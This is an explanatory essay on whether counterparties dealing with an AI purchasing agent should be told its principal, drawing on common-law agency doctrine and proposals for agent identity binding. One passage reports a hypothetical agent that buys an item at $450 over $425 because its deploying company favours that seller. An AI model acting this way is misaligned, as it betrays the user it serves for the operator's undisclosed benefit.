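# Should counterparties always be told which human or firm stands behind an AI agent?

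## What a counterparty can be told about an agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as ordering goods, sending messages, browsing websites or making phone calls. The human or firm it acts for is its principal. The counterparty (legal texts say "third party") is whoever deals with the agent on the other side, such as a shop, a supplier or a restaurant taking a booking. A counterparty often cannot tell who the principal is. The same problem has arisen with human agents for centuries. The common law, the body of rules that judges in England, the United States and many other countries have built up case by case, generally lets a principal stay hidden, partly because the counterparty can hold the human agent to the contract. A counterparty cannot sue software, so lawyers and engineers now disagree about whether counterparties need the principal's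 name, or whether it is enough that somebody can reliably find the principal when a deal goes wrong.

Suppose a company that makes water pumps is running low on motor controllers, and an AI agent orders $40,000 worth for it from a supplier. The agent compares prices, settles a delivery date by email and agrees to payment in thirty days. The pump maker is the principal. It subscribes to a procurement service, which is the operator because it deployed the software, configured it and connected it to the pump maker's stock records. The operator pays a model vendor, which hosts the AI model on its own computers and keeps the account records. The supplier is the counterparty, and it has seen only a few emails so far.

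Firms already buy in roughly this way. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), agents were negotiating terms and closing deals by July, while companies were still working out how much authority to give them. In November, Shao (2026) reported in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* that companies could give an agent a budget and a set of rules for choosing software on Amazon's marketplace. The sum is plausible too. Vladimir Keil, who runs the procurement start-up Lio, says that customers first let its agents negotiate alone over a few thousand dollars, and later over tens or hundreds of thousands. Keil was selling a product, but according to the same interview, which 鲍 wrote up in Chinese in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*, a large company may well not haggle over a $40,000 bill because its buyers have no time.

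The roles can overlap. A large manufacturer might configure its own agent, making it both operator and principal. Other parties also affect what an agent does, and *AI Agents are not ready* lists trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users. It is still useful to distinguish the operator from the principal, because their interests can conflict. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys at $450 because the company that deployed the agent has an arrangement with that seller.

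The law may also treat the operator differently from the software it runs. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for another and under the other's control. A company can be a legal agent, but Kleinberger (2011) notes that a machine or computer program cannot. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* raises the possibility that a customer is the principal and the company providing the AI agent is the customer's legal agent. The procurement service would then be the pump maker's legal agent, whatever the status of its software.

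### Four facts about the order

The supplier might learn four different things here, and it can learn some of them without the others.

A counterparty might learn that it is dealing with software, which affects what kind of mistakes it should expect. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. A supplier who knows that an order came from software might call someone before shipping anything odd, but knowing this does not help the supplier collect $40,000.

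An identity check can reveal as little as the fact that a real person is responsible for an agent, as Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Combined with a limit on accounts per person, even this makes it harder to place orders with a supplier under fifty invented identities, though the supplier still cannot judge whether the real person is solvent.

The supplier can also be told the principal's name, which lets it run a credit check, ask about the pump maker's reputation and, if necessary, address a lawsuit. The name is different from an identifier for the software, such as a serial number that lets the supplier recognise the same agent next week. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) notes that several existing naming schemes establish that an agent is valid and let other systems locate it, but do not tie its actions to a human who is liable for them.

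Last, the supplier might learn what the software is authorised to do. The supplier may know that the agent belongs to the pump maker without knowing whether the pump maker allowed it to spend $40,000. Chan and colleagues propose certificates that would accompany an agent and state, among other things, how much autonomy it is allowed. Such a certificate could confirm a spending limit of $50,000 without naming the principal. How far the supplier should rely on it depends on who issued it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified the privacy practices of websites, often without carrying out any checks. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

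### Who receives the name

So far we have considered only telling the supplier who stands behind an agent. But other people can be told too, and much of the disagreement over AI agents is about who should be told.

Chan and colleagues use the term identity binding for verifying a legal identity and then linking it to an agent or to the agent's actions. Neither step requires anyone to publish the identity. They compare this to the way a licence plate and a registry connect a car to a person. Other motorists can note down the plate without learning whose it is. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between association, which ties an agent to a verified principal, and disclosure, which reveals that principal to someone.

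For the $40,000 order there are three candidates to receive the name. One is the supplier itself.

Another is a platform or payment firm that sits between the two sides. When a shopper pays by card, the shop does not investigate the shopper's finances. The card issuer declines the payment or, as Riedl and Desai describe it, either advises the seller on whether the buyer can pay or takes on the risk itself. The shop therefore needs to know much less about the shopper than the issuer does. The pump maker's order is riskier for the supplier, which agreed to wait thirty days for its money. Unless another firm has promised to cover the debt, the supplier is the one giving credit.

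The remaining candidate is a public authority. He and colleagues describe a Chinese national system, built to launch in the third quarter of 2026, that ties each registered agent to a verified principal without revealing the principal's name to platforms or counterparties. A legal authority can recover the name by compelling two separate government agencies. A public register, by contrast, need not include the principal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that guidance from the Cyberspace Administration of China calls for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, deployment method, interface protocols, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. Those entries would help someone investigate a faulty product, but the supplier or a court could not learn from them alone who ordered the motor controllers.

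A demand that AI agents "disclose who they work for" is incomplete unless it specifies which facts they must disclose and to whom. A pump maker that is willing to give its name to a bank might object to giving it to every supplier its agent asks for a quote.

### Disclosed, unidentified and undisclosed principals

Agency law, the part of the common law that deals with people who act for others, has terms for what a counterparty knows. H2O's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025), an entry in an open casebook for law students, sets them out in a grid based on whether the counterparty knows it is dealing with an agent and whether it knows who the principal is. The principal is disclosed if the counterparty knows both, unidentified if it knows that there is a principal but not who it is, and undisclosed if it does not know that there is a principal at all. The fourth box is empty because a counterparty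 cannot know whose agent it is dealing with without knowing that there is an agent.

American lawyers usually take the consequences from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It is not a statute, though courts often follow it. Its rules assume that the agent is a person, so for the moment let a human broker place the $40,000 order in the software's stead. Provided that the broker had authority to make the deal, sections 6.01 to 6.03 give these results:

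| Kind of principal | What the supplier knows when it makes the contract | Whom the contract binds, besides the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed (§ 6.01) | There is a principal, and who it is | The principal only, unless the broker and the supplier agree otherwise |
| Unidentified (§ 6.02) | There is a principal, but not who it is | The principal and the broker, unless the broker and the supplier agree otherwise |
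| Undisclosed (§ 6.03) | Nothing about any principal | The broker, and also the principal unless the contract excludes it |

If the broker says "I am buying for the pump maker" and the bill goes unpaid, the supplier can sue the pump maker under the contract but not the broker. If the broker says only "I am buying for a client", or orders in the broker's own name without mentioning a client, the broker is liable too.

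Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, explain the pattern by what the supplier could have relied on. A supplier that does not know the client's name cannot look into the client's assets or reputation, so it is unlikely to have trusted the client alone. A supplier that does not know there is a client agreed to deal with the broker and expected the broker to pay. Desai and Riedl add that the rules reward brokers for naming the client, because a broker who does so and has authority is not a party to the contract, while a broker who does not name the client is.

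The meaning of "disclosed principal" differs from country to country. *Understanding the agency relationship and potential for contracting with an undisclosed principal*, a note by the Irish law firm Matheson, calls a principal disclosed once the counterparty knows that it exists, "whether identified or not". The American labels are more useful here because they separate knowing that there is a principal from knowing its name, a difference that matters a great deal.

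With the AI agent back in the broker's place, a supplier that realises software is writing the emails has reason to think someone else is buying, since software has no use for motor controllers and no money of its own. The pump maker is then at least an unidentified principal. If the supplier instead thinks it is dealing with a human trader buying on the trader's own account, the pump maker is undisclosed, and the trader whom the supplier expected to pay does not exist. If the order arrives under the name of the procurement service, the supplier may know it is dealing with software and still be wrong about whose purchase it is. In this last case, there is at least a company in the broker's position. In the other two, the supplier has a second person to sue according to the table, but it is not obvious that there is one.

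The table also took the broker's authority for granted. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) distinguish two sorts. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, on the basis of what the principal has communicated to it, that the principal wants it to take the action in question. An agent has apparent authority when the counterparty reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. (*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses another common name for apparent authority, "ostensible authority".)

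An agent can have apparent authority without actual authority. If the pump maker has told its human head of purchasing never to spend more than $25,000 on one order, the head of purchasing has no actual authority to spend $40,000. But the pump maker also supplied the job title, the company email address and the order forms, and a supplier who reasonably relied on them can hold the pump maker to the contract. Riedl and Desai give a similar example involving a vice-president's business card, and observe that this rule puts the risk of a misleading impression on the principal, who can manage it.

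A supplier who doesn't know the principal exists cannot rely on apparent authority, which requires a belief about the agent's authority that is traceable to the principal. Section 6.03 of the Restatement therefore requires actual authority to bind an undisclosed principal. Section 2.06 gives the supplier some protection, because an undisclosed principal may not rely on private instructions that cut the agent's authority below what a counterparty would reasonably have assumed had it known of the principal. A pump maker that bought through a broker without being disclosed might still have to pay the bill despite its private $25,000 limit. The definition of actual authority is awkward to apply to an AI agent, because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed.

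People disagree about what counterparties should be told when the agent is software. One view keeps the common law's starting point, that there is no general duty to name a principal, and a supplier who cares can ask and refuse to deal if it gets no answer. A second view would have the agent name its principal to every counterparty. Riedl and Desai come close to this view when they propose that developers train agents to treat disclosure as part of honesty. A third, defended by He and colleagues, is a design that withholds the name from everyone in the transaction but lets a legal authority trace it. A fourth would give the supplier a guarantor with assets, such as a card network or an insurer, that answers for the deal. Riedl and Desai also allow that a seller may need the identity of the principal "or the identity of a financial guarantor".

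## Why the common law lets a principal stay hidden

A hidden principal generally has no duty to come forward, but it may come forward and enforce the contract against a seller who had never heard of it. The main defence of this rule is that the seller still gets everything it bargained for and gains a second person to sue.

### A sale to a competitor

Kelly Asphalt Block, a paving company, wanted asphalt blocks from a competitor, Barber Asphalt Paving. Kelly's president suspected that Barber might refuse to quote a price, although it had never refused before. Kelly therefore used an agent, Booth, who obtained a quotation, ordered the blocks in his own name and paid with Kelly's money. The blocks were unmerchantable, and Kelly sued for damages. Barber kept the money but argued that it would never have sold to Kelly, so its consent was unreal and the contract was void for mistake.

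Cardozo (1914), in *Kelly Asphalt Block Co. v. Barber Asphalt Paving Co.*, rejected this argument for New York's highest court. He reasoned that a contract fails for mistake if one of the supposed parties is missing, as might happen when a customer orders goods from one merchant and a different merchant fills the order. No party was missing here, because Barber was dealing with Booth, "the precise person with whom it intended to contract", and got the benefit of Booth's character and means. Booth owed the price just as if he had been buying for himself.

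Cardozo then compared the case to one in which Booth bought for himself but privately expected to transfer the contract to Kelly later. That expectation would not have undone the sale, and Cardozo saw no reason why a private intention to act for Kelly should. The only remaining issue was that Kelly's president suspected Barber might refuse, and Cardozo would not let one side's secret belief cancel a contract that was complete in form.

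Booth did not lie. He never mentioned Kelly because Barber never asked, so Cardozo could leave open what happens when an agent falsely denies having a principal. It is hard to feel very sorry for Barber, which knew that Booth had an interest in Kelly's business and could have asked who the blocks were for.

### Lord Lloyd's five rules

The usual modern summary of the English rules comes from a case about a shipwreck. In September 1983 Typhoon Ellen sank the *Osprey*, a 52-metre sailing ship, off Hong Kong. Eight of the nine crew died, according to SCMP's *Osprey case decision by Law Lords*. The families of two of them won compensation from the ship's owner, Axelson, and then damages for negligence. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Siu Yin Kwan and another v. Eastern Insurance Co. Ltd* puts the damages at $589,091 and $443,000. Axelson went into liquidation without paying any of the compensation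 or damages.

The families sought payment from the insurer, Eastern Insurance, under a Hong Kong ordinance that lets people with a claim against an insolvent company pursue its insurer. Eastern refused to pay because the policy was in the name of Richstone Industries. Richstone had taken out the insurance as Axelson's agent but had signed the proposal form without saying it was an agent. The families could recover only if Axelson had rights under the policy.

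In December 1993 the Privy Council, a court in London that then heard final appeals from Hong Kong, decided for the families. Axelson was an undisclosed principal, and Eastern was liable to it on the policy. Lord Lloyd's judgment in *Siu Yin Kwan and Another v Eastern Insurance Co Ltd* gave five rules, which come to this:

1. An undisclosed principal can enforce a contract that its agent made, and the counterparty can enforce it against the principal, as long as the agent had actual authority.
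2. The agent must have intended to act for the principal when making the contract.
3. The agent can also sue on the contract, and the counterparty can sue the agent.
4. Any defence that the counterparty has against the agent also works against the principal.
5. The contract can shut the principal out, expressly or by implication, and the circumstances may show that the agent was the only party on its side.

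Even insurers have long dealt with people who they know may be acting for unnamed clients, and have not asked for the names, according to a text on the legal database i-law. The applicant must still reveal any material circumstance that relates to the hidden principal, so an insurer can be entitled to the facts that bear on the risk without being entitled to the name.

### What the counterparty gets in return

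If a human broker orders the motor controllers without mentioning the pump maker, the supplier has a claim against the broker, as it expected. If it later learns that the broker was acting for the pump maker, it can sue the pump maker instead.

The fourth rule keeps the counterparty from ending up worse off when the principal sues. Singapore Law Watch's *Law of Agency*, a guide by the legal scholar Tan Cheng Han, gives the example of an agent who owes a customer $1,000. The customer buys goods from the agent for $1,500, not knowing that they belong to someone else, and the hidden owner sues for the price. The customer can set off the agent's debt and pay only $500. Tan explains that the customer may have chosen to buy from this agent because it could deduct what the agent owed.

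The counterparty cannot collect twice, and English law also makes it choose whom to sue. Lord Justice Males (2025), in *Berge Bulk Shipping PTE Ltd v Taumata Plantations Limited & Ors*, repeats Lord Sumption's statement that the third party "must irrevocably elect" between suing the agent and suing the undisclosed principal. A supplier that knows about both and chooses the broker may give up its claim against a solvent pump maker, only to find that the broker has no money.

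This seems harsher than necessary. *The Undisclosed Principle of Undisclosed Principals* (1975), a comment in the McGill Law Journal, points out that suing the agent on the contract is consistent with then suing the principal, who stands behind the same bargain. A court could prevent double payment by deducting whatever the first defendant has paid.

The claim against the principal is also harder to win than Lord Lloyd's summary might suggest. Berge Bulk had chartered two ships to a New Zealand company, TPT Shipping, to carry logs to India. When the bills of lading, the documents that entitle a buyer to collect the cargo, did not arrive in time, Berge Bulk agreed to deliver without them in exchange for TPT Shipping's written promise to cover any resulting loss. Losses followed, and TPT Shipping became insolvent. Berge Bulk then tried to sue three forestry companies whose agent had sold the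 logs, arguing that they were TPT Shipping's undisclosed principals.

Some facts supported this argument. The forestry companies reimbursed TPT Shipping for freight, and their logs accounted for 555 of its 873 charters over five years. But the Court of Appeal held that Berge Bulk did not have a good arguable case, so the English courts had no jurisdiction over the claim. TPT's group had set up the shipping company to keep the risks of chartering there. The forestry companies also had a procedure for approving such promises on their behalf, and nobody had followed it.

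Males starts from the presumption that a company contracting in its own name is contracting for itself. A claimant who wants to infer agency from the companies' behaviour must show conduct that makes sense only if one was acting as the other's agent. Paying the costs of a contract and enjoying its benefits is not enough.

A counterparty therefore cannot assume that the richest firm behind a deal is liable for it. A firm can arrange its business so that a thinly funded company really is the only buyer. Evidence of what the firm and that company agreed will usually be in their own files, which the counterparty may not see until it has sued.

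### Purchases the principal had forbidden

A hidden principal may also say that the agent was not allowed to make the purchase. The Queen's Bench dealt with this in *Watteau v. Fenwick* in 1892. A man named Humble had transferred his beerhouse to a firm of brewers and stayed on as manager, with his name still on the licence and over the door. The brewers let him buy bottled ales and mineral waters, and were to supply everything else themselves. But Humble bought cigars and Bovril on credit from a supplier who had never heard of the brewers. When the supplier found out about them, he sued them for the price.

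The brewers' barrister argued that a principal who has kept quiet has not led anyone to believe anything about the agent's authority. Because the supplier had trusted Humble alone, he said, it could hold the brewers liable only by showing that they had actually authorised the purchase. Mr Justice Wills disagreed. On that argument, he said, a supplier would lose whenever an undisclosed principal had secretly limited the agent's authority. He compared the brewers to a dormant partner, who shares in a business without customers knowing and cannot escape its ordinary debts by pointing to a private agreement with the active partner. Cigars were an ordinary purchase for such a house, so the brewers had to pay.

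Rogers (2004), in *A Case harshly treated?*, reports that academics condemned this decision and that judges mostly distinguished or ignored it, though none had overruled it. The decision fits badly with the first of Lord Lloyd's rules, which requires actual authority. In the dispute over the logs, Males refused to let a fictional authority replace actual authority, because the undisclosed principal doctrine was "already anomalous".

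American law reaches much the same result as *Watteau* through the rule on private instructions in section 2.06 of the American Law Institute's Restatement. The section also covers a principal who knows that its agent is acting without authority. If the pump maker notices its broker placing unapproved orders and realises that suppliers may act on them, it must take reasonable steps to warn the suppliers. Otherwise it is liable to any supplier who justifiably relied on an order and suffered a loss as a result.

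### Convenience and cost

Lawyers usually justify the doctrine by its convenience. According to Singapore Law Watch's guide, the counterparty often does not care who the principal is, particularly when buying or selling goods. Some agents trade for themselves and for clients on the same day, and would find it a nuisance to separate the two. An agent may also fear that a customer who learns the client's name will go straight to the client next time.

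Letting the principal sue directly also saves a step. *Implied Terms in Undisclosed Agency* (Tan, 2021) explains that without the doctrine, the principal could still compel the agent to lend its name to a lawsuit against the counterparty. The result would often be the same, but it would take more litigation, and there would be complications if the agent had died or become insolvent in the meantime.

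Rasmusen (2003) offers a more ambitious defence in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*. He argues that the loss from a bad contract should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it at the least cost, and that this is usually the principal. In his model, an agent sometimes orders the wrong thing, and both the principal and the counterparty can make this less likely by taking care. The principal can choose a better agent, pay for good work and check up on it. The counterparty is there when the agent places the order and may notice that something is odd.

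It is fair for a principal who conceals the agency to bear more of the risk, because the concealment removes the counterparty's reason to be careful. Suppose a shop lists a refrigerator for $400 and a buyer offers $700 for slightly faster delivery. A shop that knows the buyer is someone's agent has reason to wonder whether the client would want this, but if the buyer seems to be acting for himself, the shop can reasonably assume he is in a hurry. The same reasoning applies in *Watteau*, because the brewers could supervise Humble and the cigar supplier did not know that anyone needed to.

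Rasmusen does find a drawback. The seller receives the benefit of the principal's credit without having paid for it, and this windfall can prevent a good deal. In his example, an agent with no assets wants to buy goods on credit that cost the seller $90 to produce. The agent can resell them for $105, unless there is a recession, which has a 10 percent probability and would make them worthless. The goods are worth $94.50 on average, so they are worth producing. The seller expects to go unpaid in a recession and asks for $101 to compensate. But a solvent principal behind the agent would have to pay the $101 even in a recession and would lose $6.50 on average, so the principal stays out. A price of $92 would suit both sides because the principal is certain to pay, but the seller does not know that.

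The principal could solve this by having the agent ask for a clause that excludes anyone else's liability, but asking for it would reveal that there was someone else. Rasmusen still thinks the ordinary rule is efficient, because most such contracts benefit both sides and the principal is better placed to watch the agent when they do not.

When a hidden principal gives the agent money for goods and the agent becomes insolvent before passing it on, courts have disagreed about whether the seller can recover from the principal. American courts traditionally did not allow it, reasoning that the seller had relied only on the agent's credit. English courts did, which could make the principal pay twice. Rasmusen prefers the English rule because the principal was in the best position to make sure the seller received the money.

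### Buying land without being noticed

So far, secrecy has been mostly harmless to the counterparty. In land deals, though, the buyer hides because the seller would charge more if it knew who was buying. That makes secrecy harder to defend but also more valuable.

Suppose that ten adjoining lots are worth $1 million each separately and $15 million together. A developer openly buys nine of them for $9 million. The owner of the tenth can now demand almost $6 million, since the developer will otherwise be left with nine ordinary lots. That price would give one seller nearly all of the gain from combining the land. Every owner would therefore like to sell last, and a developer who foresees this may never start. Cunningham (2013), in a working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, adds that owners are often unsure how large the gain is, which may make it even harder to agree on how to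 divide it.

Secret buyers avoid the problem because each owner thinks they are selling an ordinary lot. Disney used dummy entities to buy tens of thousands of acres near Orlando before local people worked out what was happening, as the property lawyer Kearns recounts in *Assemblages 101*. The legal scholar Daniel Kelly argues in *The "Public Use" Requirement in Eminent Domain Law* that private developers can generally buy through secret agents, so the government does not need to use eminent domain, its power to take land in exchange for compensation, on their behalf. If developers had to name themselves to every owner, they would have a better argument for asking the government to force the sales.

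Harvard University also bought 52.6 acres in Boston anonymously through an agent, the Beal Companies, and revealed the purchases in 1997. Harvard's spokesperson, Joe Wrinn, called this "fiscally prudent". He speculated that if sellers had known the buyer was Harvard, which had an endowment of more than $9 billion, they would have pushed prices beyond what it was willing to pay, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Harvard U. quietly buys up 52.6 acres of Boston-area land* (1997).

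The amount Harvard saved by buying in secret is hard to estimate. In 2000 it bought 48 acres from the Massachusetts Turnpike Authority under its own name for $151,751,636, or about $3.2 million an acre. It later bought an adjacent 91 acres from the same seller for $75 million, or about $820,000 an acre. Harvard Magazine attributes the drop to a cooler property market and to the turnpike and railway lines running across the land. The price per acre differed by a factor of almost four even though the buyer's identity was known in both sales. We would therefore learn little about the value of secrecy by comparing the secret purchases with nearby open ones, and Wrinn's explanation remains a plausible guess.

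Rasmusen rejects the objection that the sellers deserved a share of Harvard's wealth. He argues that a seller who was happy with the price until learning that the buyer was rich has lost only the chance to demand more, and that the land has still gone to someone who values it more. He also mentions a mining company that has spent heavily to discover that a parcel has mining potential. If the company had to buy under its own name, it would reveal that discovery to the current owner without being paid for it. The pump maker has a smaller version of this problem, since a supplier might raise the price if it knew the pump maker was running out of motor controllers.

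Boston's mayor, Thomas Menino, who was not one of the sellers, objected instead that Harvard had concealed its identity from the city. He called this "the highest level of arrogance seen in our city in many years". Harvard could have met much of this objection by telling the mayor in confidence, without telling the sellers.

### The objection from consent

Even if secrecy is useful, it is odd that a person can acquire a contract with someone who never agreed to deal with them. Contract law normally requires each side to consent to the other and, under the doctrine of privity, confines a contract's rights and duties to its parties. The American jurists Oliver Wendell Holmes and James Barr Ames denounced the undisclosed principal doctrine as contrary to common sense and legal principle, according to *The Undisclosed Principle of Undisclosed Principals*. Rasmusen agrees that the usual theories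 of contract do not explain it, because a seller who does not know that the principal exists cannot have bargained with it or relied on its promises. Lord Sumption said in a case about the Playboy Club that the rule survives "on account of its antiquity rather than its coherence".

The oldest replies try to find the missing consent. Lord Lindley said in *Keighley, Maxsted and Co v Durant* in 1901 that the contract is "in truth, although not in form" the principal's own, but this more or less assumes what he needed to show. A later English court treated a party to an ordinary commercial contract as willing to deal with an undisclosed principal (the ruling appears in Estates Gazette's *Secured Residential Funding plc v Nationwide Building Society*). Tan would likewise treat most of the special rules as terms that the law implies into the contract. Presuming such willingness is reasonable for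 a merchant who sells to anyone, but it is a fiction in Barber's case, where the seller insisted that it would have refused.

It may be better to admit that the counterparty did not consent to deal with the principal. *Undisclosed Principals in Contract* (Goodhart and Hamson, 1932) treats the contract as one between the agent and the counterparty, on which the principal intervenes from outside. The McGill comment differs slightly: the principal intervenes on the bargain, whether or not it is an enforceable contract. Because the principal controls the agent and takes the benefits, making the principal answerable seems harmless. Once the counterparty can sue the principal, letting the principal sue the counterparty seems fair, at least where it does not matter who performs.

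A ban on hidden principals would also achieve little. As Rasmusen notes, if hidden principals could not enforce their agents' contracts, the agents could buy the goods themselves and resell them to the principals. A seller with a particular enemy can protect itself better by forbidding resale to that enemy, as airlines forbid one customer to use a ticket that another has bought.

Judges have limited the doctrine's departure from legal principle by confining it to contract law. The Playboy Club wanted a credit reference for a gambler who had asked to cash cheques of up to £800,000. To conceal the purpose, it had another company ask the gambler's bank. The bank negligently gave a good reference, though the gambler had never deposited any money there. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the bank owed the club no duty of care, as UKSC Blog's *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London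 Ltd & Ors* (2018) reports. The club lost because the bank did not know it was involved and so had taken on no responsibility towards it.

The McGill comment also discusses *Danziger v. Thompson* (1944), in which a landlord claimed rent from a man whose minor daughter had signed the lease as his agent. The court allowed the claim against the father but not the daughter. The report of the case is muddled, and it is not certain that the father was undisclosed. If he was, a hidden principal can be liable even when the counterparty has no claim against the agent. But Cardozo's answer to Barber would not have satisfied this landlord, who had chosen a tenant and could not hold her to the lease. A supplier that has dealt only with software may be in the same position.

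## When a hidden principal loses the contract or must be named

The law lets some counterparties reject a hidden principal. A court may refuse to let the principal enforce the contract, and sometimes an agent must either name the principal or be solely liable for the contract.

### Personal dealings

Said had fallen out with a theatre, which twice refused to sell him a ticket. He got someone else to buy one without mentioning him, but the theatre turned him away when he arrived for the performance. He sued the managing director, Butt, and lost. Mr Justice McCardie held in 1920 that Said had no contract with the theatre. According to the summary in Legal Guide's *Principal & Third Party*, a hidden principal may not step into a contract made by an agent if the personal element is "strikingly present".

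*Dyster v Randall* reached the opposite result in 1926. Dyster wanted a piece of land and knew Randall would never sell it to him, so he sent an agent who didn't mention him. When Randall found out, he tried to back out of the sale. The court let Dyster enforce the sale because it was not a personal contract and the buyer's identity was not a material part of it.

These cases look very similar. Both sellers objected to one particular person, that person knew it, and the agent said nothing. The idea of a personal contract makes most sense when the counterparty chose the agent for the agent's own qualities. Singapore Law Watch gives the example of a painting, where the customer wants a particular painter's skill and need not accept anyone else's. But the theatre had not chosen Said's agent for any quality, and would presumably have sold the seat to almost anyone except Said.

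I think the better explanation is what each seller had to do after the sale.

Randall had to hand over the land but needed no further dealings with Dyster, while the theatre would have had to host Said for the evening. On this reading, an objection to a particular person counts when the contract requires continuing contact between the seller and that person. A supplier that only ships motor controllers to the pump maker is in Randall's position. If it had also agreed to send engineers to the pump maker's factory for five years, its position would be closer to the theatre's.

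In the Singapore Law Watch guide, Tan concedes that the law is unclear where a counterparty would have dealt with anyone except this principal. Tan would let the principal enforce the contract unless the agent had claimed to be acting only for itself. Otherwise, nobody who bought through an agent could be confident that the contract would hold, because a seller whose goods had risen in price since the sale would have a motive to come up with an objection to the buyer.

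### Terms that exclude a principal

A counterparty that cares who is on the other side can say so in the contract, and a single word has sometimes been enough to exclude a hidden principal. In *Humble v Hunter* (1848), a son signed a contract to hire out a ship and described himself as its owner. The ship belonged to his mother, but the court did not let her sue on the contract as his hidden principal. Only one of them could be the owner, so putting her in his place would have contradicted what he had signed.

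In *Drughorn v Rederiaktiebolaget Transatlantic* (1919), the agent had signed as the "charterer", the person hiring the ship. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that this did not exclude a hidden principal, because people often hire ships on behalf of others and "charterer" only identifies which side of the contract somebody is on. Similarly, a broker who signs an order for motor controllers as "the buyer" has not ruled out having a client. If the broker declared on the order form that it was buying for its own factory, the case would be more like *Humble*.

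Insurance policies tend to be more explicit about whom they cover. CMS's *Undisclosed principals* describes a dispute over the *Jascon 5*, a ship whose owner had promised to arrange insurance for the shipbuilder working on it. The policy listed the owner's group of companies and their associated businesses, but not the shipbuilder. After the ship was damaged during refloating, the shipbuilder claimed under the policy. Mr Justice Cooke held that it could not claim as a hidden principal, because the policy limited cover to the group.

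Cooke also considered whether the owner should have told the insurers about the shipbuilder. Insurers who pay a claim can normally sue whoever caused the damage, but this right may be worth much less if that party is one of their own customers. The shipbuilder's role and its effect on this right could therefore both be material facts, although Cooke left that question for trial. In the *Osprey* case, by contrast, the Privy Council had found that the insurer did not care who the insured was. Insurers need to know about a hidden principal when its identity changes the risk.

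Secrecy can also hurt the principal. Cooke thought the brokers had arguably been negligent in not getting the shipbuilder named, because they had exposed the shipbuilder to a dispute even if it had turned out to be covered.

### Lying about the principal

Agents in these cases mostly kept quiet about whom they represented. In *Archer v Stone* (1898), however, the buyer falsely denied acting for someone the owner did not want to sell to, and the court refused to order the owner to complete the sale.

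The wording of the question matters, as another case from 1898 shows. The owners of a Congregational chapel had refused to sell it to a committee of Roman Catholics. Nash then agreed to buy it, having arranged to resell it to the committee at a £100 profit. The owners argued that he was secretly the committee's agent. Mr Justice North held that their reluctance to sell to an agent of the committee was irrelevant if Nash was buying on his own account. If the owners had asked whether he was acting for the committee, he could have truthfully said no. They needed to ask what he planned to do with the chapel or restrict its resale.

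Nobody asked the agent in *Kelly Asphalt* whether he had a principal. Cardozo wrote that if an agent is asked and denies having one, the contract may be voidable for fraud, meaning that it stands until the deceived party cancels it. He did not decide whether such a lie would always be serious enough to justify cancelling a sale that both sides had already carried out, or whether a seller could cancel and still keep the full price of defective goods. He also did not need to decide whether Barber had lost any right to object by delivering more blocks after learning of Kelly's interest.

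In 1925, Massachusetts's highest court considered a case in which an agent had lied about whom he was buying for. Kaufmann, a dealer in hospital supplies, wanted some cloth that Sydeman's firm had bought from the American government. The firm refused, saying it had promised to sell such cloth for sheeting only to Harris, Kaufmann's former business associate. Kaufmann turned to Simmons, a raincoat manufacturer who was friendly with the sellers. Simmons told them he was buying for himself and ordered 10,000 yards. When 1,093 yards proved worse than the sample, Kaufmann sued, and the trial judge awarded him $710.45.

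In *Kaufmann v. Sydeman*, Wait (1925) set aside the award and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not made clear whether the sellers still cared who was buying. If they had been serious about refusing Kaufmann and would have turned Simmons away had they known the truth, Kaufmann could not enforce the sale. If they no longer cared by the time Simmons called, the lie had not harmed them and the contract was valid. Wait had little sympathy for the sellers, who had been paid more than the cloth was worth and wanted to keep the difference.

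Under section 6.11(4) of the Restatement (Third), the counterparty may cancel if the agent falsely said that it was not acting for a principal, and if the principal or the agent had notice that the counterparty would not have dealt with the principal. The second condition protects buyers from objections that nobody could have known about. Barber might have lost on that condition even if Booth had lied, because Kelly's president only suspected that Barber would refuse.

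### Deals the principal did not authorise

A hidden principal may also want to adopt a purchase that its agent had no authority to make. Approving an unauthorised act afterwards is called ratification, and it normally makes the contract binding as though the agent had been authorised from the start. English law does not allow ratification when the principal was undisclosed.

The rule comes from *Keighley, Maxsted and Co v Durant*. Roberts, a corn merchant, had permission to buy wheat for himself and Keighley, Maxsted jointly, up to a certain price. He agreed to buy Durant's wheat at a higher price and in his own name, though he privately meant the purchase to be for both of them. Keighley, Maxsted later approved the purchase, but nobody took delivery, and Durant sued the firm for his loss. The House of Lords held in 1901 that the firm could not ratify a contract Roberts had made without authority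 and without claiming to act for anyone else.

Lord Shand distinguished an agency that already exists and can be proved from "an intention locked up in the mind of the contractor", who is free to abandon it. Mr Justice Leggatt addressed the same concern in a 2016 shipping case reproduced by Legal Guide. He repeated a chief justice's remark from 1477 that "the thought of a man is not triable", and judged whether there was a hidden principal by what the supposed agent and principal had communicated to each other, not by what the agent privately intended.

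Without this rule, a firm could wait to see whether prices rose and adopt only the bargains that turned out well. But in *Keighley* the rule hurt the counterparty, Durant, who lost his claim against a firm that had approved the purchase. A court could have relied on that approval without guessing what Roberts was thinking. Unlike the English courts, the Restatement (Third) allows an undisclosed principal to ratify if the agent in fact acted on its behalf.

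Suppose the pump maker's broker has a $25,000 limit but spends $40,000 in its own name, and the pump maker decides it wants the motor controllers anyway. Under the English rule, the pump maker cannot take over the contract by approving it, though it could buy the goods from the broker. The supplier can claim only against the broker, which is all it expected when it made the sale.

### Naming the principal in court

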